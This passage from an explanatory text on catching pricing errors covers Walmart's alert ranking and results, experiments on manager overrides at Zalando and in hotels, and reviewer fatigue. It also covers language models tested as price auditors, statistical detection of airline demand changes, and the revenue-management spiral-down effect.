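A fixed number of flags also doesn't change with the number of errors. On a quiet day, reviewers may spend time on prices that aren't worth $4 to check. When a faulty supplier file arrives, they will see 20 of its errors and miss the rest. The shop can avoid the unnecessary checks by ending the list where pL falls below c, even if reviewers have time left. It should also record how many cases above that point went unreviewed, since a sudden jump may be the first sign of a faulty file.

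### A book and a seat on tomorrow's flight

Suppose a bookshop flags any price that drops by 30% or more. A book that has cost $12 for a year suddenly drops to $8. The shop would sell six copies before its next routine check, so it would lose $24 if the new price were an error. Since the price rarely changes, perhaps half of such drops are errors. The expected loss is therefore $12, so a $4 review is worthwhile.

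The airline has ten unsold seats on a flight that leaves tomorrow, and its system cuts the cheapest available fare from $400 to $280. If the cut is wrong and all ten seats would have sold at the higher fare, the airline loses $1,200, or 50 times as much as the bookshop. But large fare cuts are routine just before departure. If only one such cut in 500 is wrong, the expected loss is $2.40, less than the $4 cost of a review.

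Raising the threshold to 60% would spare the airline's analysts these flags, but the bookshop could then sell its $12 book for $5 without anyone noticing. A 60% threshold might also be too high for the same flight six months earlier, when fares move less. A 30% cut is then more likely to be an error, and the airline has more seats to lose money on.

Holding prices makes the difference larger. Holding a correct $8 price might cost the bookshop only $1 (d), because most of the sales are delayed rather than lost. With c at $4 and L at $24, a hold pays when p is above 20%, and p for this book is 50%. If holding the fare cut costs the airline two sales at $280, d is $560 and a hold pays only when p is above 32%, but the actual p is 0.2%.

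The airline could make its percentages more meaningful by comparing each fare with those on similar flights the same number of days before departure. It would still need a separate threshold for the last day, when a review finished the next afternoon would be too late to help.

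## Ranking and reviewing the flagged prices

When software flags more prices than a pricing team has time to review, the team opens some flags days later and never opens others. How much money the review saves therefore depends heavily on the order in which the team reviews them.

### Walmart's ranking formula

For each flagged item, Walmart estimates how much the error could cost. Ramakrishnan and Li call this estimate the business impact and define it as the larger of two amounts:

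profit loss = (highest reference figure − current price) × units in stock

foregone revenue = lowest figure × units in stock

The first amount applies to prices that are too low and the second to prices that are too high. Both use the six most important figures in Walmart's pricing algorithm, including the cost, the current price and the average past price, so the lowest figure in the second formula is often the item's cost.

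In an invented example, the kettle is priced at $18 because somebody entered its cost as $12. Somebody has also typed $800 as the price of a microwave that costs the shop $50 and normally sells for $80.

| | Kettle | Microwave |
|---|---|---|
| Current price | $18 | $800 |
| Cost on record | $12 | $50 |
| Competitor's price | $31 | $79 |
| Average past price | $30 | $80 |
| Units in stock | 400 | 200 |
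| Profit loss | $5,200 | Below zero |
| Foregone revenue | $4,800 | $10,000 |
| Business impact | $5,200 | $10,000 |

The microwave ranks first. Its impact would still be $10,000 at a price of $88, or even at the correct price of $80, because the second formula ignores how wrong the price is. The actual loss depends heavily on the size of the error. If the shop normally sells ten microwaves a day and makes $30 on each, it would probably lose the whole $300 a day at a price of $800. At $88, it might still sell seven and make $38 on each, so it would lose only $34 a day.

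The second formula can also determine the rank of an item that is priced too low. When the current price is the lowest of the six figures, the profit loss exceeds the foregone revenue only if the highest figure is more than twice the current price. Suppose the kettle's cost is correctly recorded as $20 and somebody types a price of $18. The profit loss is $5,200 and the foregone revenue is $7,200, so the foregone revenue determines the kettle's rank. A typed price of $16 would be a worse error, but the impact would fall to $6,400.

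Ramakrishnan and Li acknowledge that no single data source gives the true loss, but their formula needs only figures that Walmart already holds for most items. A shop that can predict how sales respond to price could replace the second amount with the profit it expects to lose before the next check.

Walmart's daily check lists items flagged by both the random forest and the Gaussian model first, then those flagged only by the random forest, and then those flagged only by the Gaussian model. It uses impact only to order items within each group, so a possible $50 error in the top group comes before a possible $50,000 error in the bottom one. If the chance of a real error is 80% for the first and 10% for the second, their expected losses are $40 and $5,000, and ranking by expected loss would reverse the order.

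### From suspected cause to correction

Each Walmart alert lists the figures that may have caused the problem. The software counts a figure as suspicious if its term in the Gaussian score is at least a quarter of the threshold for the whole score. If that threshold is 12, the cutoff for each term is 3, and the kettle's two high terms are both well above it.

The list is less helpful when only one comparison looks odd. Ramakrishnan and Li give the example of an item with a cost of $1, a price of $1 and a competitor's price of $100. The software marks the competitor's price and the cost as suspect, then adds the item's own price because it is close to the suspect cost. All three figures are on the list, so the reviewer has to look up each one.

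The suspected causes come from the Gaussian model even when the random forest flagged the price. The random forest uses many more inputs, so it may flag a combination that is ordinary under the Gaussian model. The list of suspected causes may then include the wrong figure or be empty. Reviewers should therefore use the list to decide where to look first, and shouldn't close a case just because the suspected figure is correct.

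At Walmart, a support team passes the alert to a category specialist, who corrects the data or sets a price by hand. Correcting the kettle's cost also fixes its price floor and the price of any bundle that includes it, but the distributor may take two days to confirm the right cost, while entering a price of $30 takes a minute. For a fast-selling item, the specialist should first enter a price with an expiry date, then correct the cost. Without an expiry date, the kettle could still be selling for $30 after its cost has risen to $35.

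Sometimes the shop's price is right and a competitor's price in the data is wrong. The reviewer should then remove the competitor's price and leave the shop's price unchanged. A review form needs a separate verdict for this case, because reviewers could otherwise mark it either "correct" or "wrong".

### Walmart's first two months

Walmart's alerts had only two possible verdicts. The results of the daily check over its first two months were:

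| | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Sent | 5,205 |
| Resolved | 1,625 |
| Marked as real errors | 869 |
| Marked as false alarms | 756 |

These verdicts give the 53.5% precision mentioned earlier, well below the 80% target. The developers rechecked a sample of the false alarms and judged about half of the sample to be real errors. This leaves an estimated 386 false alarms and raises the precision to 76.2%.

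By this estimate, the reviewers recorded about 370 real errors, mostly wrong competitor prices, as false alarms. Training the models on these records would teach them not to flag such errors.

Ramakrishnan and Li planned to have several people review some of the same items. Even a small sample could have revealed the problem early. Staff resolved about 190 alerts a week, so a second review of one in ten would have covered 19. The first reviewer would have marked about nine of those as false alarms, and the second would have disputed about four of the nine.

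The precision also covers only the resolved alerts, which are less than a third of the total. If none of the 3,580 unresolved alerts were real errors, overall precision would be 17% by the original verdicts, and if all were real, it would be 85%. The true figure could be close to 53.5%, but only if the resolved alerts were typical. If staff started at the top of the ranking, the unresolved alerts probably included a higher share of false alarms.

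The system sent about 87 alerts a day and staff resolved 27, so the backlog grew by about 60 a day. At 27 a day, clearing the 3,580 unresolved alerts would have taken 133 days even if no new ones had arrived. In a ranked list, new high-priority cases push older ones further down, so an alert near the bottom may never reach the top.

### When the stock sells out first

Walmart's reviews typically took a week or two. At eight an hour, the 400 underpriced kettles would sell out in just over two days, and if a bargain website posted a link, they might sell out in an hour. In either case, the shop would lose $4,800 before a reviewer checked the price.

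Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca's *Believing in Analytics* cites the penny prices of the 2014 RepricerExpress failure as an example of the danger of unsupervised algorithms. Human review a week later would have made little difference because the sellers' losses came within hours.

A slow review can still save most of the money on an item that sells slowly. If the shop sells one kettle a day, it has lost $120 after ten days, and the reviewer can prevent the other $4,680. Walmart's formula gives the fast-selling and slow-selling kettles the same impact because it uses only the stock. A shop with a ten-day queue could rank flags by the loss that will remain when a reviewer reaches them. It would then need a faster procedure for the fast-selling kettle, such as a hold or a person on call, because that kettle's place in the ordinary queue hardly matters.

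A hold needs a deadline too, because staff may neglect alerts about blocked prices, as they did at Walmart. Suppose the kettle's cost rises to $33 and the software correctly raises the price from $30 to $36. If the live check blocks the increase, the shop loses at least $3 on each kettle. At eight sales an hour, it loses at least $576 a day until someone releases the new price.

### Evidence from airlines

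A reviewer who finds the kettle's invoice can be fairly sure that $20 is the right cost, but an analyst who thinks a demand forecast is too low has no comparable record to check. The evidence is mixed on whether overrides based on such judgments improve results.

The most favourable airline figure comes from Zeni's study at US Airways, *The value of analyst interaction with revenue management systems* (2003). Zeni used an experiment to separate the analysts' effect from the system's and concluded that analysts add "up to 3 per cent in incremental revenue". Rennie and colleagues, however, summarise the study as attributing to analysts about 3% of the additional revenue earned while it ran.

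The two readings give very different amounts. Suppose an airline takes in $1 billion, of which $50 million is additional revenue. Three per cent of all revenue is $30 million, while 3% of the additional revenue is $1.5 million. The study's abstract fits the first reading better, but "up to" makes 3% the upper end of the estimate. The estimate also comes from a single airline more than twenty years ago, when the software was different.

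Rennie and colleagues also report that Mukhopadhyay and co-authors (2007) developed a way to compare adjusted and unadjusted forecasts. They found that an airline can earn significantly more if its analysts reliably improve the forecasts for critical flights. An airline still has to check whether its own analysts' overrides do this.

In *Why being passive can be unhealthy for revenue management*, Tom Bacon, an airline consultant with 25 years in the business, says that analysts' overrides are often too frequent or too large. He recalls an old study in which their changes often reduced revenue. But he opposes leaving the system alone, because it adapts slowly when demand changes suddenly. It holds seats for customers who never book when demand falls, and sells too many cheap seats before it catches up when demand rises.

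In *How to avoid bias when revenue management is a ‘human activity’*, Bacon suggests that analysts who fear empty seats may open cheap classes too readily. Empty seats are an obvious failure, while a plane full of passengers on cheap tickets looks like a success. Bacon recommends measuring whether overrides are consistently too high or too low, and setting a limit for alerting the analyst that an assumption may be wrong. For example, an analyst who opens the $120 class because she expects weak demand could get an alert if the flight sells, within three days, ten more seats than she predicted.

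Large changes to a forecast may also have little effect. Bacon's *4 metrics for measuring airline revenue performance* quotes Scott Kirby, then president of United Airlines, on a 2016 test. The airline left the forecasts alone in one set of markets, doubled the forecast for local passengers in a second, and raised the forecasts for both local and connecting passengers by 20% in a third. The outcomes of the three groups differed by only 0.2%, which Kirby blamed on the complexity of the system. Without knowing how much the markets normally vary, readers can't tell whether the overrides had no effect or whether gains in some markets offset losses in others.

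### Two experiments at Zalando

The strongest evidence on price overrides comes from the online fashion retailer Zalando. In *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (2024), Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues randomly blocked managers' overrides and compared the results. Three of the four researchers worked for Zalando.

Each week, Zalando's software forecasts demand at 15 possible discount levels and chooses a discount of up to 70% for each product in each country. Category managers, who specialise in a part of the range such as men's outdoor clothing, can replace the discount with a larger one, which must be the same in every country. The managers, not the software, choose which products to change, so this isn't strictly review by exception. A second group of managers approves the changes in batches that can contain thousands of products, but checks only the overall level of discounts.

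The first experiment covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries for 15 days. To limit the risk, the researchers ranked the overrides by the difference in predicted profit margin between the manager's price and the software's, and used only the half that they expected to do worst. The managers didn't know about the experiment, so they couldn't adjust their behaviour.

Blocking these overrides raised prices by 30% and cut revenue by 60%, but profit rose by 237%. The profit figure looks more dramatic than it is because the base was low. In one half of the sample, the products lost money at the managers' prices.

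The second experiment covered 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days and blocked all overrides in the treatment group, regardless of their predicted quality. Among products whose prices managers had wanted to change, prices rose by about 14% and revenue fell by 38%, with no statistically significant change in profit. However, blocking the half of the overrides with higher predicted quality reduced profit, while blocking the other half seemed to increase it, though the increase wasn't statistically significant.

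Zalando could therefore earn more by blocking only the overrides that the software predicts will do badly. Managers may know about a new fashion before it appears in the sales data, and the prediction helps separate overrides based on such knowledge from poor discounts.

But two weeks is a short time to judge a discount on clothes. A coat that doesn't sell in October at the software's higher price may need a much larger discount in January. If so, the experiments underestimated the value of the managers' discounts. The researchers would have needed to follow the stock to the end of the season to find out.

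An operator can run a similar test on a smaller scale by applying a random half of its staff's overrides for a month, discarding the other half and comparing the profits. The test should exclude corrections of known data errors, such as a kettle mispriced at $18, because discarding those would only lose money.

### Which overrides help

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (2020) also found that, on average, managers at a car parts retailer significantly reduced the profitability of the software's decisions when they overrode them. Those decisions concerned what to stock, so the result is only indirect evidence about prices.

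*Judgmental Adjustments of Algorithmic Hotel Occupancy Forecasts* (Koupriouchina, van der Rest and Schwartz, 2023) analysed about 20 million forecasts from 1,752 hotels. More frequent overrides were associated with better forecasts for groups and during special events, but with worse forecasts for guests who booked individually.

A plausible reason is that the manager often has information about a group that the system lacks. *Judgmental adjustments in revenue management* (Koupriouchina, 2019) cites a common definition of group business as ten or more rooms a night under a signed agreement. A manager who has just spoken to the organiser may know that 15 of a group's 60 guests aren't coming. For individual guests, the software can learn from thousands of past bookings, while the manager may have only a hunch. But the hotel study didn't assign overrides at random, so some of the pattern may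 arise because managers intervene more often when a forecast is already poor.

The design of the screen can also affect the changes managers make. In *Hotel revenue-management forecasting*, Schwartz and Cohen gave 57 experienced revenue managers the same forecasts through four different interfaces. The managers who had a slow computer and no chart made the smallest changes, about half as large as those made by a group with a fast computer. The forecasts were simulated, so no hotel's revenue was at stake. Still, a shop that redesigns its review screen should check whether the overrides change.

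OTexts' *Judgmental adjustments*, a section of a forecasting textbook, advises adjusting a forecast only when you have important information that the model lacks. Large adjustments tend to be the most accurate, while small ones, especially upward ones, tend to make forecasts worse. A large adjustment can still go too far, so this is compatible with Bacon's complaint that overrides are often too large. Suppose a hotel forecasts 100 rooms for a night on which it will sell 140. Raising the forecast to 150 reduces the error from 40 rooms to 10, while raising it to 200 increases the error to 60. Petropoulos, Fildes and Goodwin (2016) link the most damaging adjustments to such overshooting and to changes in the wrong direction.

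OTexts also recommends that people document and justify their adjustments, much as Amazon required. If small adjustments usually make forecasts worse, a requirement that discourages them does little harm, unlike one that discourages small corrections of fact.

An override can also affect later prices. Overrides change the demand data from which a pricing algorithm learns, according to CRA's *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026), a consultancy's summary of research by Chen, Cohen, Miao and Wang. If a manager keeps the kettle at $25 for three months, the software gets no new information about how many customers would pay $30. The shop should therefore record which sales were made at a price set by hand.

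Managers who receive too many recommendations may also fail to act on good ones. *On the strategic interaction of AI advisors and human managers*, a University of Salzburg summary of research by Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, reports that the volume of recommendations made it difficult for hotel managers to adjust room prices. A price may therefore stay unchanged because nobody considered it.

### Attention after many false alarms

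Reviewers may also open a flag and miss the error. People tend to stop looking sooner when they rarely find anything. In a 2005 study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers searched for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

These rates would change the choice of threshold in the invented shop with 144 pricing errors. With perfect reviewers, lowering the threshold from a score of 12 to 8 raised the net gain from $17,680 to $19,680. About 10% of the flags were real errors at the lower threshold, compared with 34% at the higher one. If reviewers missed 16% of the real errors flagged at the lower threshold, the net gain would fall to about $15,700. A 10% miss rate at the higher threshold would leave about $15,800, so the lower threshold would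 no longer have an advantage.

The exact rates probably don't carry over to pricing. The volunteers looked at each image for seconds, while a price reviewer can open an invoice or ask a colleague. About half of Walmart's resolved alerts were real errors, so its reviewers were closer to the experiment's easiest condition than to its hardest. But a reviewer who has just closed 30 false alarms may stop opening invoices, which is much like ending a search early.

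Reviewers may also trust the software too much. In a 2010 review of research on automation, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that people monitor automated systems less carefully when they have other tasks to do at the same time. The effect appeared in experts as well as beginners, and practice alone didn't prevent it. Much of the research used simulated flight or control tasks, in which people watch a system continuously instead of working through a list. The closest equivalent in pricing is a busy reviewer who checks only the figure that the software flagged.

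Computer security teams have a similar problem with alerts about possible attacks. *CORTEX* (2025) describes extreme numbers of alerts, a high share of them false, and cites the data breach at the US retailer Target, where a security product's warnings were lost among other alerts. On Amazon's marketplace, the bookseller with thousands of disabled listings had given up checking them.

An operator can measure its reviewers' attention by planting a few deliberately wrong prices in the list. If reviewers catch 18 of 20 in the morning and 12 of 20 late in the afternoon, shorter shifts or a stricter threshold may help more than another detection model. The test prices must not reach customers, and reviewers shouldn't be able to recognise them.

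### Language models as first reviewers

Since 2025, researchers have tested whether language models can do some of this work. Sartipi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Modular LLM Framework for Explainable Price Outlier Detection*, describe a system from Amazon that looks for prices that are too high. It works in three steps:

1. It finds similar products and discards those that a customer wouldn't compare with the item.
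2. It judges whether each remaining product is better or worse than the item, for example in brand, features or quantity.
3. It decides whether the price is too high and writes an explanation.

In the researchers' preferred version, a single worse product with a clearly higher price is enough to clear the item. For instance, a $150 computer mouse passes if an inferior mouse costs $180. This rule prevents many false alarms, but it can clear an overpriced mouse if the $180 is itself a typing error.

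One test used 185 products that Amazon's internal systems had flagged but human auditors had judged correctly priced. The system agreed with the auditors on 76.3% of them, so it would have removed about 141 false alarms. On a separate set of 40 products, half of them overpriced, everything it flagged was a real error, but its recall was only about 0.38.

The recall is also uncertain because the set was small. With 20 overpriced products, recall must be a multiple of 0.05, so it can't be 0.38. Most of the recall figures in the paper are close to multiples of one-eighth, which suggests they may be based on as few as eight products.

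Agreement on the 185 products is easy to misread because all of them were false alarms, so a system that cleared every price would score 100%. When the researchers counted only price differences of at least 75%, agreement rose to 94.6%, but the system found none of the overpriced products in the smaller set. With a 30% minimum, recall was 0.75 and agreement fell to 52.6%.

Suppose the shop with 200 flags, 60 of them real, let the preferred version close flags without human review. If the test results carried over, it would close about 107 of the 140 false alarms and 37 of the 60 real errors, leaving 56 flags for the reviewers. At $4 a review, the shop would save $576, but it would lose $7,400 if each missed error cost $200.

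With the 30% minimum, the system would close about 74 false alarms and 15 real errors, which would save $356 in reviews but lose $3,000. So the system would be more useful for gathering evidence or ordering the list than for closing flags by itself.

Using it to check the whole catalogue would also create too much work. It flagged 7.8% of 5,400 popular products, which was within the researchers' limit of 10%, but at that rate it would flag 78,000 of every million products.

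Sartipi and colleagues estimate that the model costs about 11 cents a product, compared with $3.33 for a person who earns $10 an hour and audits three products in that time. They say the explanations significantly reduce audit time, but they didn't measure this. An explanation could save time by showing the reviewer which products to compare, or waste it by making a wrong conclusion sound reasonable. A shop could test this by giving the explanations to half its reviewers and comparing the two groups' speed and mistakes.

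The main tests used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. Current models may do better, though not necessarily without new instructions. When the model could choose the minimum price difference, the newer Claude 4 Sonnet agreed with the auditors on 21.6% of the false alarms, compared with about 42% for the older model. The two models had the same recall.

Research on security alerts suggests a more realistic test. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) notes that a closed alert may receive no further review, so a wrong decision can let an attack continue unnoticed. Its benchmark gives a system one alert and makes it search live security records for evidence before it decides. An equivalent test for the kettle would give the model the $18 price and access to the invoices, the cost history and competitors' pages, then check whether it finds the mistyped $12.

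## Finding small errors spread over many prices

If a distributor's file understates the cost of 400 products by 10%, the shop's software cuts all 400 prices by 10%, as it did earlier when the kettle dropped from $30 to $27. Each cut looks ordinary, so a check that tests each price separately passes them all.

Mistaken price cuts are much easier to detect across many products together than one at a time. Suppose monthly changes in correct prices are independent, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 15%. A 10% cut to one product is then unremarkable. But independent changes mostly cancel when averaged, so the average change over n products has a standard deviation of 15%/√n. For 400 products that is 0.75%, so an average cut of 10% is about 13 standard deviations from zero.

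### A 20% drop that looks like 4%

Airlines have the same problem with demand forecasts. *Demand change detection in airline revenue management* (Gatti Pinheiro, Fiig and colleagues, 2022) studies sudden changes in customer behaviour that an airline can't observe directly. The pandemic caused a huge change, and analysts had to intervene manually. A special event or a new competitor can cause a much smaller change in a single market.

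The researchers, who include staff of the software company Amadeus, simulated a market with one departure a day. In the simulation, demand drops by 20% but the system keeps its old forecast. After 50 days, total bookings are only 4.3% below expectation.

The gap is small because most of the bookings in the total were made before the drop. Suppose each flight is on sale for 365 days and sells at an even rate. On the day of the drop, the 365 flights on sale have on average half their bookings, equal to 182.5 full flights. The market should then add one full flight's bookings a day, bringing the total to 232.5 after 50 days. The drop has removed 20% of the last 50, or 10, which is 4.3% of 232.5.

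The error is even harder to see in a single flight. A flight that normally ends up with 40 bookings is about one booking short if it leaves on day 50. On any plane with more than 22 seats, that shortfall is within the 5-point margin of the load-factor alert described earlier.

### Comparing two explanations

The test compares two explanations of the bookings, that the old forecast is still right or that demand has changed:

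1. The software calculates the likelihood of the observed bookings under the old forecast. If customers book independently, the probability of n bookings when the forecast is μ is e^(−μ) μⁿ / n!.
2. It calculates the same likelihood under a changed forecast, for example with demand 20% lower since a certain date.
3. It divides the second likelihood by the first and raises an alarm if the ratio exceeds a threshold. The operator sets the threshold so that a correct forecast exceeds it in only, say, 1% of tests.

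With μ₀ for the old forecast and μ₁ for the changed one, the logarithm of the ratio is

n log(μ₁ / μ₀) + μ₀ − μ₁

At 40 bookings per flight, the old forecast for day 50 is 9,300 bookings and the changed one is 8,900. If the airline has 8,900, that total is about 6,000 times as likely under the changed forecast as under the old one (the natural logarithm of this ratio is 8.7). If the old forecast were correct, the total would fall below about 9,076 only 1% of the time, so a total of 8,900 sets off the alarm.

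A single flight with 1/365 of these bookings would average 24.4 bookings, against a forecast of 25.5. The ratio would be 1.02, which is almost no evidence. Multiplying 365 such ratios together gives the same 6,000.

In practice, nobody knows the size or date of a change beforehand. The software can try several sizes and dates and keep the best fit, but it then needs a higher threshold because each extra attempt is another chance of a false alarm.

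### How long the alarm takes

In the simulations, testing 365 flights as a group reached 80% power in 34 days at a 1% false-alarm rate. Testing each flight separately took about a year, even at a 10% false-alarm rate. At that rate, the separate tests would also flag about 36 of 365 flights whose forecasts were correct.

A simplified formula for the alarm time, the number of days until the test reaches the required power, shows where the difference comes from:

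t = T (z_α + z_π) / (δ √(2Nm))

- T is the number of days a flight is on sale, here 365.
- N is the number of flights in the group.
- m is the number of bookings a flight normally ends up with.
- δ is the relative change in demand, here 0.2.
- z_α depends on the false-alarm rate α. It is 2.33 for 1% and 1.28 for 10%.
- z_π depends on the required power π. It is 0.84 for 80%.

In t days, the drop removes δNmt/T bookings. The group already had roughly Nm/2 bookings, a number that varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(Nm/2). The formula gives the day on which the loss reaches (z_α + z_π) times that standard deviation.

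Setting m to 40 makes the formula match the 34 days in the simulations. The other alarm times, in days, then follow:

| Flights in the group | 1% false-alarm rate | 10% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 646 | 433 |
| 4 | 323 | 217 |
| 30 | 118 | 79 |
| 365 | 34 | 23 |
| 1,460 | 17 | 11 |

The times of more than a year are rough estimates, because the formula leaves out chance variation in bookings made after the drop. When the time is that long, a single flight will have left before the test can reliably detect the change.

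The alarm time is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of flights in the group, so a group four times as large needs half the time. This is because lost bookings grow in proportion to N, while chance variation grows only with √N. The size of the drop affects the alarm time more than the number of flights does. A 10% drop takes twice as long to detect as a 20% drop, and the airline would need four times as many flights to detect it as quickly. Detecting a 5% drop in the group of 365 flights would take 135 days.

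Much of the delay comes from old bookings in the total, which an airline could exclude by counting only the past week's. At 40 bookings a day, the forecast for a week is 280. A 20% drop removes 56 bookings, or 3.3 standard deviations, which is enough for 80% power at a 1% false-alarm rate. However, this method needs an accurate forecast for that particular week. A fare sale or a school holiday that has moved could shift bookings by 20% without any lasting change in demand.

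All these times assume, for simplicity, that customers book independently and that the forecast is exactly right until the day of the drop. Real forecasts are often slightly wrong. If the forecast of 9,300 bookings were 2% too high all along, the false-alarm rate would rise from 1% to about 34%. Larger groups make this worse, because adding flights reduces chance variation but not a bias that all the forecasts share.

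### What grouping loses

An alarm for 365 flights doesn't show which flights have changed. If demand moves from the morning flight to the evening flight, the total stays the same and there may be no alarm.

Grouping also dilutes a change that affects only some of the flights. If demand drops by 20% on a tenth of them, the total drops by 2%, and detecting the drop across the whole group takes 338 days. Testing the affected flights separately would take only 107. The best groups therefore contain items that share a likely cause of error, such as all products in one distributor's file or all flights in a market that a competitor has just entered. An operator can test several groupings at once, though each adds false alarms.

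The 400 products at the start have another weakness. Their prices may all fall for one legitimate reason, such as a January sale, and then the changes don't cancel in the average. If any two products' price changes have a correlation of ρ and each change has a standard deviation of σ, the average has a standard deviation of

σ √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With σ at 15% and ρ at only 0.1, the average over 400 products has a standard deviation of 4.8% instead of 0.75%, so the 10% cut is only about two standard deviations from normal. Adding more products barely helps. The shop can reduce the problem by comparing the 400 products with similar ones from other distributors, since a general sale would lower both groups.

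### What a forecast error costs

Fiig, Weatherford and Wittman (2019) link a 10% error in the demand forecast to a loss of about 1% of revenue. Suppose the market with one daily flight sells 40 seats at an average of $200, or $8,000 a day. If the loss grows in proportion to the error, a 20% error costs $160 a day. That comes to about $5,400 over 34 days, or about $58,000 if nobody notices for a year.

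Amadeus' *Innovative airline revenue management forecasting gives SAS 30% enhanced accuracy* makes a similar claim for a product the company developed when the pandemic made old booking data irrelevant. Amadeus estimates that forecasts at Scandinavian Airlines became 30% more accurate and that this raised revenue by 1%. This estimate would agree with the earlier one if the airline's forecasts had been wrong by about a third beforehand, but it comes from the company that sells the software.

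The effect of correcting a forecast also varies too much between flights for a single percentage to describe. In a simulation by Rennie (2019), correcting one kind of forecast error raised revenue by 10.4% when demand was 150% of capacity, but lowered it by 2.6% when demand was 90% of capacity. The software used EMSRb, whose bias a wrong forecast can partly offset. An airline should therefore use the 1% figure to decide whether a test is worth building, and estimate the loss in a particular market before correcting the forecast there.

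### Errors that confirm themselves

The group test needs a fixed forecast for comparison. Revenue management systems normally update their forecasts from recent sales, which gradually corrects many errors but can make others worse. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) describes how wrong assumptions about customers can steadily reduce an airline's sales of expensive tickets, the number of seats it reserves for them, and its revenue.

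The model has two fares. The airline uses Littlewood's rule to set a protection level, which is the number of seats it keeps for the expensive fare. The rule protects a seat as long as the expensive fare, multiplied by the chance of selling the seat at that fare, is more than the cheap fare. If the fares are $400 and $100, that chance must be above 25%. The protection level is then the number of seats that will meet demand for expensive tickets 75% of the time.

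Littlewood's rule assumes that each customer wants only one of the fares, but many people who would pay $400 will take a $100 seat if they see one.

Eijken (2009), in *The Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*, a student thesis based on the model, works through a plane with 60 seats and 50 customers per flight. All 50 would pay the expensive fare but buy the cheap one when they can. The airline starts with the best possible setting and protects every seat:

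| Flight | Seats protected | Sold at $400 | Sold at $100 | Revenue | Load factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 50 | 0 | $20,000 | 83% |
| 2 to 4 | 50 | 40 | 10 | $17,000 | 83% |
| 5 to 16 | 40 | 30 | 20 | $14,000 | 83% |

On the first flight, everyone pays $400 and the system records demand for 50 expensive tickets. It therefore reserves 50 seats at $400 on the second flight and offers the other ten at $100. Ten customers buy the $100 seats, 40 pay $400, and the system records demand for 40 expensive tickets.

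After four flights, three of the four records are 40 and one is 50. Since 75% of the records are now at or below 40, the rule lowers the protection level to 40. Twenty customers then get cheap seats and the system records a demand of 30. From flight 257, about eight months in if the flight leaves daily, all 50 customers pay $100. Revenue is then $5,000 a flight, a quarter of what it was at the start.

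The load factor is the same on every flight, so comparing it with last year's doesn't reveal a problem. Comparing revenue with last year's would work at first, because flight 366 earns $5,000 and flight 1 earned $20,000. But from flight 622 onwards, the flight a year earlier also earned $5,000. Comparing each flight with the one before is no better, because revenue changes only five times, and in a real market those changes would be mixed with ordinary variation.

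Measures of forecast accuracy are misleading here. On the second flight, the airline forecast demand of 50 and sold 40 tickets at $400, so the forecast looks too high, although all 50 customers would have paid that fare. By flight 1,025, the protection level is zero and the airline sells no $400 tickets. The forecast now matches sales exactly, even though all 50 customers would still pay that fare.

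This error comes from treating the number of customers who bought expensive tickets as the number who would have bought them if no cheap seats had been on sale. Better customer records wouldn't prevent it, since Eijken's example assumes that the airline sees every customer, including any it turns away.

### When the spiral goes down

Whether the protection level rises or falls depends on demand and on the forecasting method. In Eijken's example, revenue falls because there are fewer customers than seats. If there were as many customers as seats, the protection level would stay where it started, and if there were more, it would rise. With a method based on the normal distribution, the protection level falls whenever the cheap fare is more than half the expensive one, which Eijken notes is often the case in practice.

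Pricing errors can affect full planes too. Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004), in *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*, an early version of the 2006 paper, simulate a plane with 100 seats and a cheap fare at 70% of the expensive one. Three groups of customers arrive in turn, averaging 50 people each: those who want only the cheap fare, those who take the cheapest seat available, and those who want only the expensive fare.

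The best protection level is 95. The airline's mistaken model starts from a 50-50 split between the two kinds of ticket and gives a level of 70, which is not far off. But as the airline updates the level from its own sales, the level falls towards zero, the worst possible value. If the expensive fare is $100 and demand is average, a level of 70 earns $9,100 and a level of zero earns $7,000. The plane is full in both cases, and the airline would have earned more if it had never updated the model.

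Airlines had some protection against this when cheap tickets came with restrictions, such as a minimum stay, that kept business travellers from buying them. Fiig, Isler and colleagues write in *Optimization of mixed fare structures* that the growth of low-cost airlines led many competitors to drop such restrictions. Those that did not modify their revenue management systems had fuller planes but lower average fares and less total revenue.

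An example in their paper shows why a full plane can be a bad sign. A flight has 100 seats and six fares from $1,200 to $200, with no restrictions, so everyone buys the cheapest fare on sale. About 77 people would pay at least $600, and selling to them brings in $46,100. Nearly 104 would pay at least $400. Offering that fare fills the plane but earns only $40,000. An analyst who saw 23 empty seats might offer the $400 fare and lose the airline $6,100.

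### Breaking the loop

Fiig and colleagues address this with the adjusted fare described earlier, which subtracts the money lost when existing customers switch to cheaper tickets. The adjusted fare for the $400 class is −$172, so the system keeps the class closed. Calculating it requires a forecast of how many people would pay more, which past sales alone don't provide. Some airlines therefore distinguish in their forecasts between customers who always buy the cheapest ticket and those who will pay for a particular feature, such as the right to change the booking.

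Eijken tested a simpler correction, a version of a standard seat-allocation method that accounts for customers who switch fares. It weakened the spiral in simulations but didn't eliminate it. Eijken also warns against making it the main goal to prevent the spiral, since a method can do so and still earn little. For example, reserving every seat on every flight for the expensive fare would prevent the spiral, but it would earn little where most customers can't afford that fare.

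An airline can look for a spiral by tracking the share of tickets it sells in each fare class, and by keeping a copy of an old forecast that the system doesn't update. A falling share of expensive tickets on equally full planes is a reason to investigate, but it isn't proof, because customers may really have become less willing to pay.

The airline can find out which it is by closing the cheap class on a few randomly chosen flights. One such flight on Eijken's route after flight 257 would earn $20,000 instead of $5,000. If the customers wanted only cheap seats, the airline would lose at most the $5,000 the flight normally earns.

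## Recognising prices that look normal and are wrong

The tests described so far compare a price, a cost or a forecast with another figure. They miss an error if the other figure is wrong in the same way, or if the price changes after the test. They also pass a price that the software calculated correctly from correct data but that the seller would refuse to charge if they saw it.

### Prices that match a wrong benchmark

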